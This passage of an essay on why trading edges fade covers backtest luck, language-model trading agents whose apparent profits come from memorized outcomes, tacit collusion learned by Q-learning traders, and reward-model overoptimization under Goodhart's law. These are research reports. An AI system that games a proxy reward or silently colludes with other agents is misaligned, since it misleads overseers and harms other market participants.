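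The foreign returns are more useful for estimating the most that luck could have contributed. If the true patterns are equally strong everywhere, luck could have accounted for at most about a third of the original US returns. The US decline was 62 per cent, which leaves nearly 30 percentage points for something else, close to the 32 that McLean and Pontiff estimated by a different method. The match is only rough, because the patterns may be weaker abroad. Falck and colleagues also found a weaker result in eight foreign markets, where the average Sharpe ratio, adjusted for the smaller number of shares, was about 40 per cent of its original US level.

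Data from before the original sample offer another check, since nobody could have crowded into a strategy decades before its discovery. Jacobs and Müller cite a study by Linnainmaa and Roberts (2018) of 36 patterns based on company accounts. After allowing for movements in the overall market, the patterns' returns were about 60 per cent lower than in the original sample both before it began and after it ended. Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute the difference to luck in the original sample. The similar shortfall in both periods is strong evidence for that, unless markets in the earlier decades were too different for a real pattern to have worked. The question is still unsettled, because Chen and Zimmermann (2018), whom Jacobs and Müller also cite, estimate that removing the bias cuts the original returns by only 12 per cent.

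### Profits that survive only on paper

Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, report that Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) found, like McLean and Pontiff, that returns decline after publication but remain substantial and statistically significant. This is evidence that the published patterns were not just accidents. Falck and colleagues note that Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen also proposed shrinking each measured return towards zero to allow for luck, which makes the later decline look smaller.

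Gonçalves and colleagues examined 177 strategies and asked whether an investor could have earned the returns that remained after publication. They measured alpha, the return that a strategy's exposure to the overall market does not explain. The average alpha after publication was positive and highly significant (t-statistic 9.43). But the usual calculation assumes the investor held the best mix of the strategy and a market index for that period, which she could have known only in hindsight. When they used the best mix from before publication, the average alpha was close to zero (t-statistic 0.38).

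For example, suppose the index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and the strategy one of 0.6, with equal volatility and no correlation. The best mix has 60 per cent of the money in the strategy. After publication, the strategy's Sharpe ratio falls to 0.2. The best mix now has a third in the strategy and a Sharpe ratio of about 0.45, so the strategy is still worth holding. An investor who keeps 60 per cent in it gets 0.39, which is worse than holding the index alone. The medians in the study were similar: the best share in the strategy was 62 per cent before publication and 36 per cent after it.

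Such a strategy still has an edge, but an investor who does not know how much that edge has decayed may put too much money into the strategy to benefit. Even when Gonçalves and colleagues allowed for the decay seen in earlier strategies, the average alpha remained near zero. Investors who combine many strategies and bet cautiously on each can do better.

### Edges that an AI model remembers

A language model can show a false edge even if its developer tests it only once. Text from 2020 in its training data may describe how a company's shares reacted to that year's results. In a backtest on 2020, the model can reproduce the memorized reaction instead of predicting it. The apparent skill disappears when the test moves past the training cutoff, the date the model's training data ends.

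Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested for this with 598 earnings announcements by large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Trading agents built on five language models decided before each announcement whether to buy or sell, although one model ran only on recent events. The agents saw only information that was public at the time and paid trading costs. In the named condition, an agent saw the company's ticker and the dates. In the blind condition, Wang replaced the company with an alias, masked names, products and dates in the headlines, and rescaled the prices.

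In a separate memory test that supplied only the ticker and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the five models, correctly called the direction of the share-price reaction for 59.2 per cent of the announcements before its cutoff and 53.3 per cent of those after it. The first figure is far above chance for that many announcements and is hard to explain without memory, because the model had no other information. The second is within the range expected from chance. With only 137 announcements after the cutoff, the drop between the two figures could also be due to chance.

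The largest trading gain came from another model, a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent that reasoned in several steps. Before its cutoff, it earned 32.6 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) per announcement when it saw the company's name, but only 1.4 in the blind condition. After the cutoff, it lost 25.5 basis points per announcement when it saw the name. Part of that reversal reflects the market, because buying before every announcement made money in 2020 and lost money in 2026.

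Comparing named and blind runs on the same announcements removes most of this problem. After allowing for exposure to the market and other common factors, seeing the name added 30.3 basis points before the cutoff and subtracted 22.0 after it. Memory can explain why the advantage disappeared but not the negative effect after the cutoff, which may be due to chance because its 95 per cent interval just includes zero.

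The other models that ran on all the announcements, including GPT-5.6 Luna, showed little difference between named and blind trading. Luna's result shows that a model can have memorized outcomes without its trading agent making much use of them. A name can also help for legitimate reasons. When Wang tested the agents on 409 sharp falls after bad news, names often improved their choices, but for the agents that reasoned in several steps, the benefit did not shrink after the cutoff. The names may have helped by indicating what kind of company was involved. The evidence for memory is therefore strongest when the benefit of the name disappears at the cutoff.

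Wang's paper is a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Wang ran each model once and covered only 56 companies, all still listed. But an earlier study the paper cites, *Profit Mirage*, also found that the profits of AI trading agents vanished after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

A higher bar for statistical significance would not have caught the problem. The named Gemini agent's gain before its cutoff had a t-statistic of 3.71, well above the threshold of 3 meant to guard against strategies that succeed by luck. Testing on more old announcements could make an edge based on memorized outcomes look even more convincing, because the model may have memorized those outcomes too.

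### What each cause predicts

The causes often overlap. Part of a fund's apparent edge may have been luck, and rivals may erode another part. Crowding can raise returns at first, because new investors bid up underpriced shares and those who already hold them make a one-off gain. Returns are lower afterwards. Gonçalves and colleagues cite evidence from Pénasse (2022) of unusually high returns around the end of the original sample and just after publication.

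The table compares chance and memory, where the edge was never real, with crowding and outside change, where it was.

| What to check | Chance | Memory | Crowding | Outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When profits fall | As soon as the strategy meets new data | At the model's training cutoff | After rivals find the signal, sometimes over years | When conditions change, even if the signal is still secret |
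| Years before the original sample | No profit on average | Profit if the model remembers those years | Profit | Profit if conditions were similar |
| Markets with few rivals | No profit on average | Profit if the model remembers those markets | Profit continues | Profit continues unless the change reaches them |
| Shares that are cheap to trade | No larger fall than elsewhere | No general rule | Larger fall than elsewhere | No general rule |
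| Other investors' trading | No change linked to the signal | No change linked to the signal | More trading on the signal, and returns that move with other known strategies | Possible change, but not caused by the signal |
| Hiding names and dates from an AI model | Little effect | Profit on old events disappears | Little effect | Little effect |

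## Whether AI traders make edges shorter-lived

People who argue that AI shortens the life of an edge usually reason that AI trading systems learn from much the same data with much the same methods, so they produce much the same signals. The systems would then buy and sell the same shares at the same time, and this crowding would make each signal stop being profitable sooner than it did when people looked for signals by hand.

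The link between agreement and crowding has good theoretical support. When nine traders in Kyle's model have the same information, each earns 93 per cent less than a lone trader with that information would. But the model assumes that the traders agree and that they compete. Finding out whether AI systems do agree, and how fast their edges fade, requires empirical evidence.

### How much AI signals agree

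Funds are adopting AI. *Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, cites a 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of fund managers expected to make more use of AI in investing, compared with 20 per cent in 2023. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen, reports that all of the 50 largest institutions now mention AI in their filings, compared with about a quarter in 2016. However, two funds that both mention machine learning in their filings can make opposite trades.

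Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, describe two programs disagreeing about one headline. In December 2023, the health insurer Cigna dropped its pursuit of its rival Humana and announced a large share buyback. A commercial sentiment tool rated the news as good for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium. Even models from the same developer made different trades in this study. On an average day, GPT-4 picked about 20 shares to sell short, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 picked about six. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, argues more generally that a program that studies prices and one that reads company reports can draw different conclusions from public information.

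Better models should agree more often because they are right more often. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both correctly predicted the market's immediate reaction to overnight news on about 93 per cent of days, judged by whether the portfolio as a whole moved the right way. Traders who agree for this reason will crowd one another. But traders can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that naive traders can together produce good prices, but that the argument for this assumes their errors are independent. If fifty funds misread a headline in the same way, they push the price away from its proper value and create an edge for anyone who reads the headline correctly.

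Meng and Chen argue that AI systems will keep getting more alike because every institution can get the best machine-readable data, managers risk less by using standard methods, and AI systems can copy a published signal within days. These reasons are plausible, but they are not backed by measurements. Meng and Chen suggest measuring similarity from real holdings, for example by counting how often two AI funds trade the same share in the same direction. They would also apply these measures to funds that do not use AI, since funds can trade alike for other reasons.

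### A news strategy that faded

Lopez-Lira and Tang also provide evidence from real share prices that an AI edge has already shrunk. In the October 2025 version of their study, they gave GPT-4 about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US companies, published between October 2021 and May 2024. This version of GPT-4 was trained on text up to September 2021, so it should not have memorised the returns that followed the headlines. They asked it whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain news for the company's share price in the short term.

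Most headlines came out overnight. For these, the strategy bought shares with good news at the market open, sold short those with bad news, and closed its positions at the end of the day. Most of the price reaction had already happened by the open, with shares up by an average of 1.27 per cent on good news and down by an average of 1.79 per cent on bad news. The strategy profited because prices kept drifting in the same direction during the day. It made 34 basis points a day before trading costs, 26 of them from the short sales, and its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was 2.97. Trading costs of 20 basis points per round trip would have wiped out the profit, so only traders with very low costs could have profited from it.

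The Sharpe ratio fell from each period to the next. The standard errors in the table are rough estimates, calculated as one divided by the square root of the number of years, the same rule used earlier for the hundred worthless strategies.

| Period | Sharpe ratio, per year | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
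| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The fall from 6.54 to 1.22 is about twice its standard error, so chance would not often produce it. But the 6.54 covers a single quarter. Without that quarter, the fall is from 3.68 to 1.22, about 1.3 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that AI adoption caused the decline. More than half of the fall had happened by 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November that year, or GPT-4 until March 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang note that GPT-3.5 was available from March 2022, and they cite a study by Sheng and colleagues (2024) that found a sharp rise in the use of generative AI by hedge funds and other asset managers in 2022. This could explain part of the early decline. However, GPT-3.5 was a weaker guide than GPT-4 to trading on the same news, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.66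 over the whole period. Lopez-Lira and Tang call their evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions may have contributed.

If AI did cause the decline, it may have done so through correction as well as crowding. In the model that Lopez-Lira and Tang use to explain their results, some investors at first grasp only part of what a news story implies. A good language model could help those investors correct the mistake that the strategy exploits, while skilled traders could crowd the strategy by using better models to pursue the same drift. Both would lower the Sharpe ratio, so we can't tell them apart from the yearly figures.

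The strategy also used the same version of GPT-4 throughout, while other investors' tools improved. In the model, an AI system must exceed a certain quality to make money, and that threshold is higher when more other traders read news well. So the decline may partly reflect a fixed AI system falling behind, and a newer one might still have had an edge in 2024.

Many tests of AI trading agents leave out details that matter. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested systems based on language models on actual trading decisions, and only 47 reported explicit trading costs. As the headline strategy shows, costs can determine whether a strategy had any profit to lose.

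### A half-life of 18 months

Meng and Chen put a number on how much AI shortens the life of an edge. Their half-life is the time a newly discovered signal takes to lose half of its initial excess return:

h = ln 2/(θ + δ)

θ is the monthly rate at which the signal fades without AI, and δ is the extra rate that AI traders add. θ is set at 0.012, which gives the signal a half-life of about 58 months when δ is zero. For the half-life to fall to 18 months, θ + δ must equal 0.0385, so δ must be about 0.027, more than twice θ.

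Meng and Chen's 18-month half-life is an input to their model, although they present it as what the model implies at current levels of AI use, which they put at about 70 per cent of institutions. In their table of parameter values, they list it as an estimate from how quickly signals faded in 2020–2024, and they calculate δ from it. A half-life of 10 or 30 months would have fitted the formula equally well, with a different δ.

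In Meng and Chen's model, each additional AI trader shortens the life of signals by less than the one before, although they say that the effect grows "at an increasing rate". They prove that the half-life falls along a convex curve, meaning one that flattens as it falls. If δ rises in proportion to the share of institutions using AI, going from no AI users to 10 per cent cuts the half-life from 58 months to 44. Going from 70 to 80 per cent cuts it from 18 months to a little over 16, so if the model were right, most of the decline would already have happened.

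The formula for the AI effect has problems of its own:

δ = Nφρa/λ

*N* is the number of institutions, φ is the share that use AI, ρ is how closely their signals agree, *a* is how aggressively they trade, and λ is price impact. Buying an underpriced asset removes the mispricing by pushing up the price, so an order should close more of the gap when λ is large. But the formula divides by λ, so taken literally it implies that a mispricing disappears fastest where orders barely move the price.

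In Kyle's model, informed traders place bigger orders when price impact (λ) is low, and the bigger orders exactly offset the lower impact. *N* informed traders close N/(N + 1) of the gap, whatever λ is. Bigger orders therefore wouldn't justify dividing by λ in that model. Meng and Chen divide by λ in every case they check, whether it rises, falls or stays the same as AI spreads.

The role of ρ matters more for the argument about similarity. In the model, each AI trader sees the true signal plus an error, and ρ determines how much of that error the traders share. If ρ is zero, their errors are independent and largely cancel out when many of them trade, so their combined order pushes the price towards its proper value. Yet the formula then makes δ zero, as if these traders had no effect. Raising ρ adds a shared error to their combined order, and it is hard to see why that should correct prices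 faster.

The race that Holden and Subrahmanyam described, in which traders who know the same thing rush to use it first, is a better reason to think that similarity speeds up decay. Meng and Chen's formula does not include that race.

There is also some confusion between the half-life of a signal and the life of a trading pattern. A signal in this model is a gap between price and value that new shocks keep reopening, and its half-life is how long one such gap takes to close halfway. A fund that trades a recurring pattern needs to know whether gaps will keep appearing and how much each will pay. In Meng and Chen's equations, if AI use stays constant, the average profit also stays constant, at a level proportional to 1/(θ + δ). With their numbers, AI traders reduce the profit to about 31 per cent of its earlier level, where it remains. By contrast, a pattern that lost half its return every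 18 months would be down to 1 per cent of its original return after ten years.

Meng and Chen also propose a way for the pattern itself to weaken. AI systems retrain on recent market data, which their own trades have changed. With the same numbers, a pattern that would have predicted a return of 1 per cent without AI trading seems to predict about 0.31 per cent. Meng and Chen then assume that heavy trading on a signal also makes its future gaps smaller, while new mistakes by other investors make them larger. They call the outcome "signal extinction", but here too the signal settles at a lower level instead of disappearing. Once AI use (φ) passes a threshold φ*, the variance of the gaps falls to (φ*/φ)² of its original value. If the threshold were 35 per cent, the variance would be a quarter of the original at today's 70 per cent AI use, and still 12 per cent of it if every institution used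 AI. The signal would nearly disappear only if the threshold were close to zero.

In Kyle's model, a gap still closes further when more traders are informed, so AI may well be shortening the life of some edges. But Meng and Chen's model does not support the 18-month figure.

### Simulated funds in the news

Meng and Chen tested their model on simulated institutions, whose portfolios they built to match the statistical properties of the holdings reports that large US investment managers file each quarter. Those reports contained 99.5 million positions between 2013 and 2024. In the simulation, portfolios became 42 per cent more similar, and those of AI users 58 per cent more similar. They also simulated hedge fund returns, in which the median quantitative fund's alpha fell from 3.6 to 1.0 per cent a year. They chose the size of that fall to match a shortening of half-lives from 60 months to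 18, so it is not evidence that half-lives shortened.

Meng and Chen acknowledge in their conclusion that they relied on simulations and that nobody has yet established a causal link. A quick reader could miss this because one chart's caption describes the similarity figures as coming from the filings. The Straits Times said that Meng and Chen had studied nearly one million institutional fund holdings and found portfolios growing more alike as AI spread. It also repeated the 18-month figure and the claim about an increasing rate. The newspaper warned that most research of this kind uses simulations, controlled experiments or limited data, but it did not mention that the holdings were among the things Meng and Chen simulated.

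Meng and Chen also describe tests that would use data from real funds. One would compare funds that already traded on text with funds that did not, in the months around the release of models such as ChatGPT. If AI causes crowding, the first group's returns should become more alike and its alpha should fall faster. The paper's main text gives the results they expect from this test but no estimates.

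### Traders that learn to hold back

In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) also gives a lack of suitable data as one reason for recommending experiments on simulated AI traders. His own experiments suggest the opposite of Meng and Chen's. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that AI traders with the same kind of information can learn to trade less aggressively, and so keep profits that competition would have destroyed.

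In the earlier example, four informed traders make 1,000 each if they compete, or 1,250 each if they act together and stop at a price of 105. But any one of them could then earn more by ordering more, at the others' expense. People usually need to talk to each other to keep such an arrangement going, and those who enforce competition law look for signs that they did.

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders in a version of Kyle's model with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every combination of a situation and an order size. A situation consists of the last price, the value of the last asset, and the value of the current one. After each round, the program adjusts one entry using the profit it just made and the estimated value of its new situation. It usually chooses the order with the highest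 estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and these random trials become rarer until they stop. The programs cannot communicate and have no information about who they are trading against. They still settled, in two different ways, on smaller orders and earned more than competing traders would.

In the first, the programs punish one another for trading too much. Early in training, when everyone's orders are random, large orders seem most profitable. All the programs then place large orders, which moves prices a lot and lowers profits. Through occasional random trials, they learn that smaller orders earn more after a round in which the price moved only moderately. As more programs choose smaller orders in that situation, prices keep moving moderately and the situation recurs. After a large price move, though, large orders are still the best choice, so all the programs return to them for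 a while. A program that trades too much therefore tends to set off a period of low profits for all of them, itself included, although nobody designed this as a punishment.

This only works if traders can tell from the price whether somebody cheated, which they cannot do in Kyle's original model. In the example, noise traders' orders typically move the price by 5 when the informed traders act together, so a price of 108 could mean that the others cheated or just that noise traders were buying. Less noise trading would not help, because the market maker would make prices more sensitive to orders and the noise would still move the price by 5.

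Dou and colleagues therefore add a market maker who dislikes holding a large stock of shares, and a large group of investors who ignore news, buying when the price is low and selling when it is high. Prices then depend more on how readily those investors take the other side of an order, and less on what the market maker infers from it. With many such investors and little noise trading, the programs can detect when one of them trades too aggressively, and the punishments work. This form of collusion breaks down when there are few such investors or a lot of noise trading.

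The programs often hold back in those conditions too, because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a large order earns 12 on average, but noise traders make each result either 36 or −12. An order one-sixth the size earns 10 on average, with results of either 14 or 6. The program starts with the correct averages and moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards each new result. One bad result lowers the estimate for the large order from 12 to 6, and the program switches to the small one. The small order never earns less than 6, so its estimate never falls to 6, and the program has no reason to switch back.

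After a lucky result, by contrast, the program keeps placing large orders, so later results bring the estimate back down. Each program loses a little by avoiding large orders, but it gains more because its rivals avoid them too. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and use "artificial intelligence" for the punishments.

Noise does not prevent this second kind of collusion. The collusion relies on the programs not going back to test large orders, so it should weaken if they keep experimenting, or if a rival that learned differently places the large orders and takes the profit. Similarity among traders usually lowers profits, but here it keeps them high because all the traders share the same flaw. Dou and colleagues found that collusion raises the colluding traders' profits, although Meng and Chen cite them as showing that AI collusion further compresses returns.

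In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. That is a fair legal objection, but how long an edge lasts depends on whether the traders leave part of the mispricing in place, not on what their behaviour is called.

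It is less clear that real trading firms would behave like these programs. Q-learning is a basic method, and a firm that experiments with random orders in a live market loses money on its mistakes. Newer methods may need less experimentation. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites work by Frick (2026) in which more modern learning programs reached prices above the competitive level after much less training, though those programs were pricing products, not trading shares.

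Dou and colleagues also give their traders a new asset in every round, so their experiments do not show how long a single mispricing lasts. They show that traders who keep getting good information can go on profiting from it together. Whether they can do so probably depends on how many traders there are. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes one model in which five competing programs are enough to bring prices back to the competitive level, and other research in which adding programs does not always do so. In a large stock market, which has far more than five funds, the number that matters is how many trade on the same signal.

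## How far edge decay resembles Goodhart's law

Edge decay is closer to Charles Goodhart's original remark than to the usual wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made a narrower point in 1975 about patterns in monetary data that failed when central banks relied on them.

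### What Goodhart and Lucas claimed

In 1970 Goodhart helped the Bank of England estimate how much money people and firms would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. If it was, the Bank could control the amount of money by changing interest rates, and would not need the direct controls on bank lending that had applied almost continuously since 1939. The Bank used his work as one argument for dropping those controls, and dropped them in 1971.

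In his memoir, *Whither Now?*, Goodhart recalls that the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates implied. He attributes much of this to the reform, which freed banks to compete for deposits. They offered such high interest that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Goodhart (2014) adds in *Competition and Credit Control* that a banking cartel had fixed the gaps between interest rates for decades, so nobody had experience of what would happen when those gaps changed.

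Similar relationships failed in other countries, usually most badly for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to guide policy. Goodhart based his remark on these failures when he said at a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Chance may explain some of what he observed, because each country tended to choose the measure with the most stable record so far, and the best of several records, like the best of a hundred backtests, will usually look worse afterwards.

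A year later, the economist Robert Lucas made a more systematic argument, now known as the Lucas critique. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy in force, so a relationship estimated under one policy cannot predict what will happen under another. Steele's example of the shared idea is wedding rings, whose sales may predict births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children anyway. Lucas also offered a remedy, which Goodhart's remark did not. Forecasters can model how rational people would respond to the new policy instead of extrapolating from their behaviour under the old one.

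Strathern's version concerns a measure that stops being informative once people are judged by it. The Lucas critique involves no measure or target and assumes only that people behave differently when their circumstances change, which makes it the closest of the three to edge decay. It applies to backtests as well as to central bank forecasts, because a backtest shows how people traded before anyone was exploiting the pattern.

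### Four ways a measure can fail

Later writers extended Goodhart's remark to any proxy, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the goal they care about. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a proxy and the goal to collapse. They describe four variants and acknowledge that these do not match what Goodhart was originally discussing. Each variant has a counterpart in trading.

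Regressional failure comes from random error. If a proxy equals the goal plus noise, picking the highest score partly selects for noise, as when a researcher picks the best of many backtests. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, the real share of an unusually high score is the variance of the goal divided by the sum of the two variances. In the earlier example of ten-year backtests, that share was a half. With only one year of data, the variance of the noise is ten times as large, and a strategy with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.0 has an expected true ratio of about 0.09. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest variant to deal with because one can estimate the noise and discount for it, although discounting only corrects the forecast and does not improve the chosen strategy.

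In extremal failure, optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which it tracked the goal. A strategy that outgrows its market can fail this way. Suppose the share in Kyle's model is worth 110 and trades at 100, and each share bought raises the price by 0.005. A program that has only bought 100 shares at a time makes 950 per order on average, or 9.50 a share. Profit is nearly proportional to order size when orders are small, but if the program assumes the same rate at any size, it will predict a profit of 19,000 from buying 2,000 shares. It will make nothing, because its own order will push the price to 110. At 3,000 shares it will lose 15,000.

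Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. A fund would cross such a boundary if its holding grew so large that the fund had to disclose it and rivals began to copy it.

Causal failure happens when the optimiser intervenes in the system and breaks the link between proxy and goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one place slow the wind. A trader can safely use a correlate of future returns as long as her trades don't affect it. But suppose a program has learned that prices that rise in the first hour tend to keep rising, which happens because early rises usually come from informed buyers. If the fund running the program grows until its own morning orders raise the price, the program will respond to that rise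 by buying more. Informed buyers didn't cause this rise, so the price will probably fall back.

In adversarial failure, another agent with different aims causes the collapse. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives two examples from financial markets, both of which are forms of counter-exploitation. One is momentum ignition, in which a trader makes real trades to start a price move that will draw in others, then profits from the move. The other is spoofing, which is illegal, in which a trader posts orders she means to cancel so that programs monitoring the order queue detect demand that does not exist.

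The other three variants can occur without anyone learning anything about the optimiser. A backtest contains noise whether or not rivals exist, and a market maker who raises the price on a large order applies the same rule to small ones. Crowding and correction fit the list only loosely. A rival can buy the same underpriced share without knowing that anyone else is using the signal, and an opponent in rock-paper-scissors who stops favouring rock is just playing better.

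### Failures among several optimisers

Manheim extended the list to failures that arise when several agents optimise at once. He counts as a failure any case where an agent that could have done well harms its own results because of what others do, even if no one intended the harm.

In accidental steering, agents together push a system past a point that none of them could reach alone. In Manheim's simplest model, that point is the level of a measure beyond which further increases do harm. He also cites two pricing programs on Amazon that together raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Simple rules can produce this. If one program always sets its price 1 per cent below the other's, and the other always sets its price 25 per cent above the first's, both prices rise by about 24 per cent each time they update.

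Manheim's second category is coordination failure, in which agents clash even though their goals could be compatible. He models agents that spend limited funds on capturing a shared resource and so have less left to use it. The firms that raced to trade faster between Chicago and New York wasted money in a similar way, because their spending did not increase the profit they were competing for.

Momentum ignition falls under what Manheim calls adversarial optimisation, and spoofing under a category that covers false or filtered evidence. Traders can filter evidence, which means hiding true evidence, by using dark pools, private venues that hide their transactions from others. A program that learns only from public trades then gets a selective record. Manheim's last category is goal co-option, in which an opponent controls the system the victim runs on and can change its reward or output. For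 a trading firm, that would be sabotage rather than edge decay.

This account comes closer to edge decay because it allows harmless individual actions to add up. But crowding need not involve a failure even in Manheim's sense. In Kyle's model, each of four informed traders places the best order she can, given what the others do, yet earns only a fifth of what a lone trader would.

### Testing the argument for a parallel

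The case for treating edge decay as a form of Goodhart's law can be set out in four steps:

1. A signal depends on a regularity in other agents' behaviour.
2. Acting on the signal reveals or disturbs that regularity.
3. Other agents gain by changing what they do.
4. So they change, and the signal weakens.

The first premise applies even to a fund that forecasts wheat harvests from satellite photographs. Wheat does not react to forecasts, but the fund makes money only while other traders forecast the harvest less well. Once they buy the same photographs, the fund will earn much less from its forecasts, even though they are as accurate as before.

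The second premise looks weakest for a trader who is too small for others to notice. If she buys 10 shares in Kyle's example instead of 1,000, she moves the price by 0.05 and leaves 99.5 per cent of the gap open. But if 200 traders of her size act on the same signal, and the market maker keeps pricing the same way, they will close the gap. This is a small-scale case of Manheim's accidental steering. Being small protects an edge only if few others have it, and it doesn't protect against a large rival who finds the same pattern in public data without seeing her trades.

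Forced traders are a problem for the step from the third premise to the conclusion, because they would gain by changing but can't. An index fund promises to match the return of a list of shares, so it has to buy a company's shares when that company joins the list. Traders who know the date can buy first and sell to the fund at a higher price. The fund could avoid this by buying at unpredictable times, but its return might then differ from the index's. A manager whose clients withdraw their money after a loss is in a similar position.

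A regularity of this kind can last for years after everyone has learned about it, but rivals may buy earlier and earlier until little profit is left for any of them. Competition used up the profit on the wholesaler's crate in much the same way.

Compensation for risk is a clearer exception to the third premise, since the people on the other side of the trade may have no reason to change. Suppose a house worth 200,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down each year. The expected annual loss is 200, and an insurer charges 260. The owner can know this and still want the policy, because losing the house would ruin her. Similarly, some investors may accept a lower average return to avoid shares that do badly in recessions, so those who hold such shares earn more on average. Publishing this fact gives neither side a reason to stop. Competition from new insurers may reduce the extra 60,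 but only to the least they will accept for bearing the risk.

Such a return is probably not an edge, because a competitor could earn it by taking the same risk, without any special knowledge. Some of the returns that McLean and Pontiff found to persist after publication may be of this kind.

Self-fulfilling predictions contradict the conclusion. The best-known example is option pricing, as described by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). An option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and a large options exchange opened in Chicago. At first, prices there differed noticeably from the formula's. Traders began carrying printed sheets of the formula's prices, buying options that looked cheap and selling those that looked expensive, and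 market prices moved towards the formula. MacKenzie argues that using the formula helped to make it accurate. The fit worsened after the crash of October 1987, when options that protect against large falls became persistently more expensive than the formula implied.

For some years, a regularity grew stronger as people acted on it, the opposite of what Goodhart's law predicts. But the traders with the sheets had been profiting from gaps between market prices and the formula's prices, and those gaps shrank as the formula became more accurate. MacKenzie's case is therefore an ordinary example of edge decay, even though it counts against the claim that use weakens a prediction. The four steps describe correction fairly well, but crowding can remove the profit even when the regularity survives or gets stronger.

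### When the measure keeps rising

Edge decay also differs from proxy failure in what the optimiser sees. In proxy failure, the measure can keep improving while the goal gets worse. A fund's profit is both its measure and its goal, so the fund sees the decay in its own accounts as other agents take or remove the opportunity.

An experiment on language models makes the contrast clearer. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested what happens when a chatbot is optimised too hard for that prediction. Because human ratings were expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised a chatbot's answers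 for the proxy score, and tracked how the gold score changed.

One method, called best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger *n* means more optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the chatbot from its original behaviour by a distance *d*, and found that the gold score follows a simple curve:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

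gold score = d(α − βd)

The original chatbot's score is set to 0. α is how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β is how quickly that improvement turns into harm. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the chatbot keeps the best of about 148 answers. If it keeps the best of 60,000, the gold score is only 0.66, although the proxy score is higher. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

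Reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself to earn higher proxy scores, also raised the gold score and then lowered it. The fall was smaller when the proxy model was larger or had more training data. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failure. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers might learn that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

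Those chatbots were built on GPT-3, which Gao and colleagues thought too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could. Later theory shows that a fall is not inevitable. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the form depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, with harm more likely when very large errors are relatively common.

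In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the proxy model stays fixed and no opponent reacts. The gold score falls because optimisation moves the chatbot towards answers that the proxy misjudges, so optimising the gold score directly would solve the problem. A fund that trains on live profit is already optimising its real goal, but its edge can still decay because others in the market react. The decay would stop if they stopped reacting.

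Both problems can affect a fund that relies on a backtest. The fund uses past profit as a proxy for future profit, and a program that searches through enough strategies may find ones that fit the past better and better but have worse prospects. Once the fund starts trading, rivals can erode whatever real edge its strategy has. Stopping the search earlier would reduce the overfitting but would not prevent this erosion.

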